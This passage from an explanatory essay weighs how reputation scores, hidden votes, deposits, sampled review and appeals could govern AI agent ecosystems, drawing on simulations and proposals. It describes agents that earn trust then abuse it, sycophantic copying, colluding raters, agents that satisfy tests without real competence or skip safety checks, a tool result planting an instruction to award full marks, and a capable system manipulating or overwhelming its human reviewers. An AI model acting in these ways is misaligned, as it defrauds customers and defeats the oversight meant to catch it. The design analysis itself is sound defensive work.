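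EigenTrust, the second method, also accounts for who trusts the reviewer. Each agent divides its trust among the agents it has agreed with in past reviews. If an agent holds 0.2 of all the trust and has agreed equally with two others, it passes 0.1 to each. Those agents pass on their trust in the same way, and a small share returns to agents that the administrators have vouched for. The calculation repeats until the amounts stop changing. False accounts that only praise one another receive almost no trust from outside their group, although this depends on the administrators choosing well which agents to vouch for.

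The system adds up the weighted votes for an entry and subtracts those against. In Johnson's simulation, an entry needed a total of at least 0.6. Two reviewers with a weight of 0.8 each could therefore outvote three with a weight of 0.3 each, since 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7.

Each reviewer can hide their vote by first submitting a cryptographic commitment to it, then revealing the vote once everyone has submitted. The commitment conceals the vote but would expose any later change to it. More simply, a trusted administrator could hold the votes until the deadline.

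Johnson tested the design on 100 simulated agents of seven types, in a moderate setting and a more hostile one:

| Type of agent | Moderate | Stress | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 | 25 | Votes according to an entry's true quality |
| Lazy | 15 | 10 | Approves everything |
| Malicious | 10 | 20 | Manipulates votes |
| Broken | 10 | 10 | Fails from time to time by accident |
| Strategic | 10 | 15 | Exploits the system within its rules |
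| Sycophantic | 10 | 10 | Agrees with the voter who has the highest reputation |
| Adaptive | 5 | 10 | Earns trust, then abuses it |

Each run had about 1,000 entries, half of them good, with five reviewers per entry. Johnson ran each version 30 times and measured precision, the share of accepted entries that were good.

| Version | Moderate | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.826 | 0.807 |
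| Full system without discussion | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Full system without reputation | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Full system with visible votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One curator decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

In the moderate setting, the full system accepted roughly 105 substandard entries per run, compared with about 130 under majority vote. It also accepted more of the good entries (99.4% against 97.1%). Under stress its advantage grew, but precision fell, partly because the proposals were worse, since accepting every proposal also gave lower precision than in the moderate setting.

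Hiding votes helped most, improving precision by 8.2 points in the moderate setting and 8.6 under stress. Reputation added 3.2 and 6.9 points, respectively. When votes were visible, the full system did worse than a majority vote, because sycophantic agents could copy the reviewer with the highest reputation and multiply that reviewer's influence. A platform that displays reputation scores beside votes as they arrive could therefore do worse than one with no reputation scores.

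### What the simulation leaves out

The agents follow fixed scripts and don't use language models. Johnson programmed a tenth of them to be sycophantic and copy the most reputable voter, so the gain from hiding votes depends heavily on that choice. The conformity experiments make copying plausible but don't show that real agents would do it this often. Discussion made no significant difference, but the simulation only adjusted the participating agents' accuracy and had them exchange no arguments.

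The simulation has a more serious omission, which is shared error. Its honest agents vote according to the truth, but 40 honest agents running on one language model could all approve the same false claim. Hiding votes cannot prevent this. Kohli's nine judges never saw one another's answers, yet together they were only about as informative as two independent judges.

Reputation could make shared errors worse, because it rewards agreement with the final decision. Suppose 80 agents run on a model that wrongly accepts a certain kind of entry, while 20 others correctly reject it. If we ignore the gradual discount on old votes, an agent that started at 0.5 and reviewed ten such entries would finish with a Beta score of 0.92 if it was wrong every time and 0.08 if it was right every time. The system would then give the dissenters less influence than a majority vote would. Johnson includes a heavy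 penalty for everyone who approved an entry that the system later retracts, but this correction works only if somebody detects the error.

The simulation also does not test sanctions. The design includes warnings, limits on activity and bans, but no agent broke enough rules to receive even the mildest penalty in any run. Johnson suggests that reputation may have contained the bad agents first, or that the thresholds were too lenient. The paper also reports that 3.3% of honest or broken agents received serious sanctions in the moderate setting, and gives the same figure for a version without sanctions. This contradicts the statement that no penalties occurred, so the figure cannot show how often the system would punish innocent agents. The simulation also kept the population fixed, so it did not test an attacker who keeps opening new accounts.

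Johnson then applied the system to 202,315 real ratings of 1,670 Community Notes. Its decisions matched X's for 98.9% of the notes, while a simple majority vote matched 99.1%. The sample contained only notes that X had classed as helpful or not helpful. It left out the undecided majority, for which the choice of voting rule probably matters most. Matching X's decision also doesn't prove that a note was accurate.

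On the 198 notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the system matched 99.5% of decisions, compared with 98.0% for majority vote, a difference of three notes. On the 222 notes with more than 200 ratings, it matched 95.0%, compared with 98.2% for majority vote, a difference of about seven notes. Reputation may help when ratings are scarce, but these numbers are too small to establish that. The replay could not test hidden votes because it used existing ratings from people who could not readily see one another's.

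## Which design features would carry over to AI agents

Many of the platforms' defences worked because people have little time to spare. Few readers would run twenty Slashdot accounts for a handful of extra votes, and few people on Server Fault contested a closed question. An agent can wait until its account is old enough to vote, use every vote, and draft an appeal in seconds. Johnson adds that many agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent may have no record of a warning it received yesterday. Sanctions therefore have to block the agent's access directly, and any deterrent has to affect its operator.

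| Feature | Why it worked among people | Would it work for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationed votes | Few people ran many accounts | Only with one ration per operator |
| Costly identity tied to an operator | New accounts took time or money | Yes, and most other limits depend on it |
| Randomly chosen raters | Attackers held few places in the pool | Yes, if the draw is among operators |
| Review of raters | Many volunteers shared the site's norms | Partly, because reviewers may share the raters' errors |
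| Agreement across differing raters | Opponents seldom agree by accident | Unproven |
| Hidden votes | People could not copy one another | Yes for panels, less so for customer ratings |
| Proof of interaction | A real purchase cost money | Partly, because operators can hire their own agents |
| Powers earned by reputation | A good record took months to build | Partly, for one kind of task at a time |
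| Public records | Outsiders could investigate | Yes, apart from confidential work |
| Appeals | Most people did not bother | Only with a limit on the workload |

### One ration per operator

Slashdot gave each moderator five votes at a time. If a directory gave five votes to each agent, an operator with 88 agents (the average per identified owner on Moltbook) would have 440. Limits on votes, appeals and panel seats therefore have to apply to each operator rather than to each agent.

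*Distributional AGI Safety*, a proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a central directory that would make such limits possible. Every agent would have an unforgeable identifier in the directory, and its owner would have to prove a legal identity before the agent could trade. The rule would also cover agents created by other agents, so an owner could not evade it by having one registered agent create a thousand more. If an agent broke trust, the directory could revoke its credentials, freeze any money it had deposited and flag its past transactions for investigation.

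This would give up some of the openness that makes reputation systems necessary, since whoever runs the directory can shut people out. It would not guarantee one ration per person, because one person can own several companies, but registering a company costs far more than generating a blockchain account. A single firm could not set up such a directory for everyone. Reid and colleagues point out that the controls needed in open environments are largely beyond the reach of any one organisation.

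*Distributional AGI Safety* also suggests very small taxes on interactions between agents, which could work without identifying the agents. It proposes charging agents to add text to a shared database, with higher fees for text that more closely repeats existing entries. A tax of one cent per rating would make 100,000 fake ratings cost $1,000, but it would also double the cost of a one-cent purchase for an honest customer who reviewed it. Agents on Moltbook already voted too rarely without a tax.

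### Choosing raters and testing the rated

X compares a note's ordinary score with ratings from a random sample of contributors. This check works only if attackers hold a small share of the pool. Suppose a directory draws ten raters from 2,000 accounts, of which one operator owns 1,000 and 1,000 different people own one each. If the directory draws accounts at random, the operator can expect five of the ten places. If it draws owners at random and then takes one account from each, the operator has about a 1% chance of getting a place.

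Sampling may work better with agents than with people in one respect, because a directory can require agents to answer as a condition of access. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), a design for rating agents that do software work, proposes assigning reviewers at random so that an agent and its reviewer can't arrange a false approval. But a random reviewer has to see the work, and the owner of a confidential contract won't want ten strangers' agents to read it.

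Randomness also matters in deciding which agents get work. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), Chard, Ellerm and colleagues present Cairn, a system in which agents look up a tool or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. They simulated a population that included persistent liars and measured detection by F1, which reaches 1 when a system catches every liar and accuses nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners in proportion to their scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners above a minimum score and confidence level, because agents that didn't qualify received no more jobs and so no more ratings.

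A directory that shows customers only its best-rated agents could stop learning about the rest. It could avoid this by sending harmless test jobs to new and low-rated agents, which would also help honest newcomers. The simulation supports a second requirement, that most raters be honest, however they are chosen. Detection of colluding groups held up only while honest raters were the majority and then collapsed quickly.

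Reviewing the raters would take much less human work than on Slashdot, where it took 5.4 human reviews per vote. Chard and colleagues had one model rate comments on Moltbook and a second model rate 3,306 of them again. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 and differed most on comments of middling quality. This suggests the ratings are consistent, but it is weak evidence that they are accurate, since two models can make the same mistake. A better check would be to plant jobs with known faults among the real ones and count how many each rater noticed. Chishti and colleagues propose weighting reviewers by their past reliability, which the planted jobs could measure.

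### What counts as a different viewpoint

Agreement between people who usually disagree is informative on X because their disagreements are real and lasting. If a Democrat and a Republican both approve of a note, party loyalty is probably not the reason. For AI raters, a "different viewpoint" could mean different instructions, a different underlying model, different evidence or an operator with different interests.

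Instructions are the weakest basis. An attacker can tell half its agents to rate as cautious buyers and half as bold ones, and the agents will then build up suitable histories on their own. Even honest instructions may not produce real variety. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure. This raised one model's compliance with workplace rules by 5.8 percentage points but had no clear effect on the other two. A platform that assigns viewpoints by instruction could therefore get different opinions from some models but not from others.

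Using different models helps less than one might expect, because models from different developers still share many errors. X's formula would also pick out whatever division among the raters best explained their ratings. With AI raters, that division might be between those that favor long answers and those that favor short ones, or between model families that each favor their own style. A translation rated highly by both those that favor long answers and those that favor short ones could still be inaccurate.

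Using reviewers with different interests and evidence seems more promising. If a translator's competitor checks its work and finds no fault, the approval is useful evidence because the competitor would have gained from finding one. An agent that compares the translation with the original has different evidence from one that only judges whether the English reads well. Competitors can also smear one another or trade favours, so this approach still needs identities tied to operators. One could test it by planting known faults in a set of jobs and checking whether agreement between reviewers with opposed interests predicts quality better than a plain average of ratings.

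### Hidden votes and proof of a real job

Software can easily hide votes until everyone has voted, although agents with the same operator could still share theirs in private. Hiding votes this way improved accuracy more than any other feature in Johnson's simulation. Keeping votes secret permanently would stop outsiders from checking the count, but publishing how each agent voted could invite retaliation. Johnson suggests keeping votes anonymous while letting each agent verify that the system counted its own.

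Customer ratings are harder to protect from influence, because customers need to see a score before they choose a seller. Cairn may show an agent a score of 0.9 and then ask for the agent's own rating. One remedy is to have a separate model write the rating without seeing the score. Cairn's add-on for Anthropic's coding agent already passes each tool call and an excerpt of the result to a small judge model. But the excerpt may contain an instruction to award full marks, so Cairn's rules give such content a zero. The judge flagged 18 such attempts on Moltbook, a count that would not include any that succeeded.

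Requiring proof that raters were customers would have excluded nearly all the ratings in the ERC-8004 registries, but operators could still have paid themselves to qualify. Even a receipt from an independent customer shows only that money changed hands. Chishti and colleagues would therefore record how someone checked the work as well as the result. They rank automatic analysis of the code below running tests on it, and tests below an expert's attempt to break it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that ERC-8004's designers similarly intended checks to become stricter as the value at risk rises. For a one-cent purchase, any check beyond a receipt may be too expensive.

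### What a good record should unlock

On Stack Overflow, a person who writes many useful answers about code gains the power to close other people's questions. Answering questions and judging which ones to close are skills that overlap among people who have spent years on the site. But Chishti and colleagues argue that an AI agent's competence at one task is a poor guide to its competence at another.

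In one hypothetical example, an agent has completed 500 debugging jobs, 92% of them successfully according to automated tests. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate on the audits according to expert reviewers. A customer needs an audit of a program that controls $10 million. A single score would probably favour the first agent, but with separate records for each kind of work, the customer would choose the second.

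Separate records also leave less evidence in each one. With 30 audits, the margin of error on the 85% is about 13 percentage points, and most agents would have no record for most tasks. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design, but it addresses a weakness of general scores. An agent can improve a general score by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also points out. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), Zhang, Ma and colleagues also favour reputations by topic, because a single score lets an agent earn trust in one field and abuse it in another.

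A good record can also make cheating more profitable. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either earn fees honestly or steal its customers' money and start again under a new name. Leaving aside future income, stealing brings in

(θ − s)v − k

where v is the money customers have entrusted to the agent, θ is the share it can steal, s is the deposit it forfeits as a share of v, and k is the cost of starting again. A better reputation increases v.

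Suppose an agent handles $1,000 a day for a 5% fee, could steal 80% of it, and would pay $100 to start again under a new identity. With no deposit, theft brings in $700, compared with $50 for an honest day. If the new identity earns nothing for n days and then recovers fully, theft pays when 700 > 50 + 50n, which means n is less than 13. An agent that handled only $100 a day would lose $20 by stealing. Directories that let agents build a reputation quickly help honest newcomers but also make this fraud more attractive.

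In the example, a deposit of 70% of the money handled would reduce the gain from theft to zero, but the agent would have to tie up $700 to earn $50 a day. Gatta and colleagues show that deposits make honest work less profitable and can change how much effort an agent puts into quality. Somebody also has to establish that a theft took place. *Distributional AGI Safety* would leave this to an independent AI overseer, which could confiscate a deposit for negligence as well as malice. Customers can usually prove that money is missing, but negligence is a matter of judgement, and agents would have good reason to contest a finding against them.

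### What a score refers to when the agent changes

A Stack Overflow user's reputation is based on the same person's past answers, but an AI agent's score may be based on a different model's work, because an operator can replace the model overnight and keep the agent's name, instructions and score.

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of such a replacement by putting three models through 5,760 runs of workplace scenarios in which someone pressed the agent to break a rule. With the same instructions and memories, Gemma complied 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. Gemma's rate was significantly higher than each of the others, although only just in DeepSeek's case, and they did not adjust for multiple comparisons. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM could have been chance.

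These differences are small, but replacing Gemma with GLM would roughly double the rate of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Customers would be unlikely to notice, because seeing about six violations in 100 jobs instead of three could easily be bad luck. Questioning the agent would not help either, since all three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run.

When an agent's model is replaced, the new model inherits the old one's history, so it may not behave as it would in a fresh agent. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a large model that took over from a smaller one wrote less about budgets and checking its work, almost as little as the smaller model had. It is unclear whether this change caused the accompanying differences in performance. But it does mean that neither the old agent's score nor the new model's general reputation reliably predicts how the new model will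 behave with the inherited history.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its model stays the same. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that lost their assigned identity on the second turn of a conversation, when the software stopped repeating the instruction that defined it. They reverted to the model's default identity, and the conversation could continue smoothly enough to hide the change.

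One response is to let old ratings fade. Cairn adapts the Beta method that Johnson uses, with a total α for good experiences and β for bad ones, both starting at 1. A rating of s, between 0 and 1, adds s to α and 1 − s to β. Whatever ratings have added to each total halves every three days. The score is

c × α/(α + β) + (1 − c) × 0.5

where c = n/(n + 3) and n is the remaining weight of all the ratings. An agent with 40 fresh ratings of 1 scores 0.94. If its operator then installs a worse model and the next five customers give it 0, it still scores 0.85. If the 40 good ratings were nine days old, they would count as only five, and the same complaints would bring the score down to 0.50.

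Fast forgetting penalises agents with few customers. The same agent's score would fall from 0.94 to 0.72 after nine days without a rating, even though the agent itself had not changed. In the simulation, Cairn caught 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad. But those agents gave only wrong answers after the change, which is much easier to detect than a rise in violations from 3% to 6%.

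Another response is to attach ratings to a particular version of an agent. Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose binding together the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity that authorities can hold to account. This would reveal changes to the code, but might not reveal changes that an outside supplier makes to the model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) calls for explicit rules on what must stay the same when an agent moves to a new model and who may authorise its successor.

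Operators would put off security fixes if every update erased an agent's record. But if updates never affected the record, operators could earn a reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. A reasonable compromise would keep a long-term record for the operator, start a new record for each version and give the new version only part of the old one's standing. Test jobs after each change could restore the rest. These jobs should measure what the agent does under pressure, because the models in Kang and colleagues' tests could not be told apart by their promises.

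### Records that outsiders can check

Public edits helped expose the Orangemoody network on Wikipedia, and public ratings let researchers find weaknesses in Community Notes that X then addressed. Agents could make this kind of scrutiny easier, since they can leave complete logs that other agents can search. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes storing the logs so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and analysing payments for signs of collusion, such as money moving in a circle between supposedly independent agents.

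Some collusion would leave no record of messages or payments. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high just by watching one another, and raters might start rating one another highly in a similar way. An investigator could find the pattern in the logs but no evidence of an agreement, and might wrongly accuse agents that rate one another highly only because they run on the same model.

Operators will also want to keep some records private. A company won't publish unreleased code so that strangers can check a review of it. Chishti and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that reveal a result without revealing the material behind it, but these take extra computing power. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes hiding details of the monitoring system from the agents. This makes the system harder to evade, but it also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Stack Overflow made the same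 choice with its vote-cancelling script. A directory could reduce the problem by publishing its error rate on a random sample of cases while keeping its detection rules secret.

A warning in a public record is useful only if customers can find it. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's records using descriptions of tasks and checked whether the tool that an agent had used appeared in the top five results. The tool appeared in 34% of searches when its reviews were mostly negative and in 72% otherwise, because complaints resembled the task descriptions less closely than success stories did. An agent that searches for a good translator may therefore never see the warnings about a bad one. Someone also has to act on the evidence. Complaints about Croatian Wikipedia were visible for years before anyone removed the administrators responsible.

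### Appeals when objecting costs nothing

Suppose an ecosystem makes a million decisions a day about its agents and 1% of them impose a sanction. If operators appeal a tenth of the 10,000 sanctions and each appeal takes ten minutes, the day's appeals take about 167 hours, which requires about 21 reviewers working eight-hour days. If agents appeal every sanction, the system needs about 208 reviewers. If reviewers have weekends off, the figures rise to 29 and 292.

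A large company could pay for human reviewers, but an open registry with no operator has nobody to hire them. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that human checks may become infeasible at high volumes, and that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people doing them.

A filing fee would discourage hopeless appeals. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, ten minutes costs $5. Suppose the system refunds the fee when an appeal succeeds. Appealing is then worthwhile when

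pL > (1 − p)F

where p is the chance of success, L is the value of having the sanction lifted and F is the fee. For an agent that stands to regain $50, an appeal with a 60% chance of success is worth filing ($30 against $2) and one with a 5% chance is not ($2.50 against $4.75). But an honest agent with only $2 at stake would not file even the strong appeal, while a fraudster with $1,000 at stake would file the hopeless one. A fee in proportion to the agent's recent income would work better, provided the fraudster cannot hide income in other accounts.

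Johnson's design deducts reputation instead of money for frivolous disputes and rewards successful ones. The penalty would restrain an agent that expects to stay, but an agent facing a permanent ban has little reputation left to lose.

Limiting the number of appeals each operator can file would cap the review work. If the 10,000 sanctions fall on 2,000 operators and each may file one appeal a day, there can be at most 2,000 appeals a day, which about 42 reviewers could handle. Operators would also have a reason to choose their strongest case. The limit would be unfair if one faulty rule suspended 500 of an operator's agents at once, so a single appeal should be able to cover all sanctions with the same cause. Johnson limits disputes per agent, which an operator with many agents could easily get around. No agent in the simulation filed enough disputes to reach that limit.

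Sampled review, the method closest to Slashdot's metamoderation, takes the same amount of work however many agents complain. Reviewing 500 randomly chosen sanctions a day would take about ten people. If 20% of the sanctions were wrong, reviewers could use a day's sample to estimate the error rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. They would directly correct only about 100 of the 2,000 wrongful sanctions. But automated systems tend to repeat their mistakes, so finding one faulty rule in the sample could lead to hundreds of decisions being reversed.

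For agents, sampled review looks like the best foundation, with a limited number of appeals per operator for mistakes that affect only one agent. Fees are more useful for discouraging operators who repeatedly lose appeals. Reviewers should be independent of the original decision. Excluding the original reviewers from the new panel, as Johnson does, may not ensure this, because agents running on the same model may repeat the original error.

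A system can also reduce the number of cases that need a decision. Johnson would accept a proposed entry automatically if no agent objected within a few hours, and call a vote only after an objection. This would save a great deal of work if agents read the proposals. On Moltbook, most posts and comments received no votes, so silence usually meant that nobody had given an opinion. For agents that seem to be malfunctioning, Johnson proposes a temporary quarantine that reduces their influence without counting as a punishment. Because the quarantine is temporary, operators have less reason to appeal and mistakes do less harm.

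### What raters cannot see

The strongest case against relying on reputation is that none of the defences against false ratings would help when customers can't judge the work. Suppose a translation agent leaves out a clause that limits the customer's liability. The customer can't read the original, finds the English fluent and gives five stars. A thousand customers like this would give the agent an excellent score, and every rating would be honest, independent and backed by a real payment.

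Competition could make the problem worse. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents can learn to satisfy whatever test reviewers apply without becoming more competent. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that safety checks take time and money, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one. If customers see the price and speed but not the checks, ratings will favour the careless agent.

The same problem arises in shared knowledge bases, for which *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* proposes nine principles. Johnson's later paper explains that one of them is to judge how participants behave instead of whether they are right, as Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee does. Wikipedia can do this because its editors also look up the sources. An agent that politely cites a nonexistent book has still followed the procedure, so the review also requires outside verification.

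Johnson identifies another limit to rules of conduct. A group of agents could bias results by voting only when their votes would help their side. None of them would break a rule, and checking any one agent's record would not reveal the plan.

Supporters of reputation systems can reply that much work is easy to check. A customer knows whether a file arrived and can run a program to see whether it works. Chard and colleagues' simulation offers some support for using reputation scores on such work. Scores came within 0.017 of an agent's true success rate on average, but the honest raters always knew whether an answer was correct, unlike a customer who receives a translated contract and can't read the original.

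Some hidden faults come to light later, for example when a missing clause decides a court case. A system could let customers revise old ratings and penalise everyone who had approved the work. The agent may have disappeared by then, so these measures would work only if its operator can still be found or the system still holds a deposit.

A directory could pay experts to inspect a random sample of jobs for faults that customers would never discover. If an agent saves $1 by skipping a check and inspectors examine 1% of its jobs, the penalty has to exceed $100 to make skipping unprofitable, or $200 if inspectors notice only half of the skipped checks in the jobs they examine. An agent that earns a few cents per job won't have deposited that much, but its operator might make one larger deposit to cover all its agents.

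Other protections do not depend on anyone's opinion. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a classification by Hu and Rong that lists reputation as one of six bases for trust between agents; others include proof, stake and constraint. A customer who worries that an AI translator will copy a contract can run the translator on a computer with no outside connection, and then doesn't need to know whether previous customers trusted it.

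Inspection and popularity can give very different results. Chard and colleagues' judge model rated three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, and the agents' average marks were almost unrelated to their karma (correlation 0.02). The judge was also an AI and may have had blind spots, so the result does not show which agents were trustworthy. But it suggests that a directory should keep the two kinds of evidence apart. The directory could show customer ratings for speed and reliability, which customers can observe, and inspection results for accuracy and safety.
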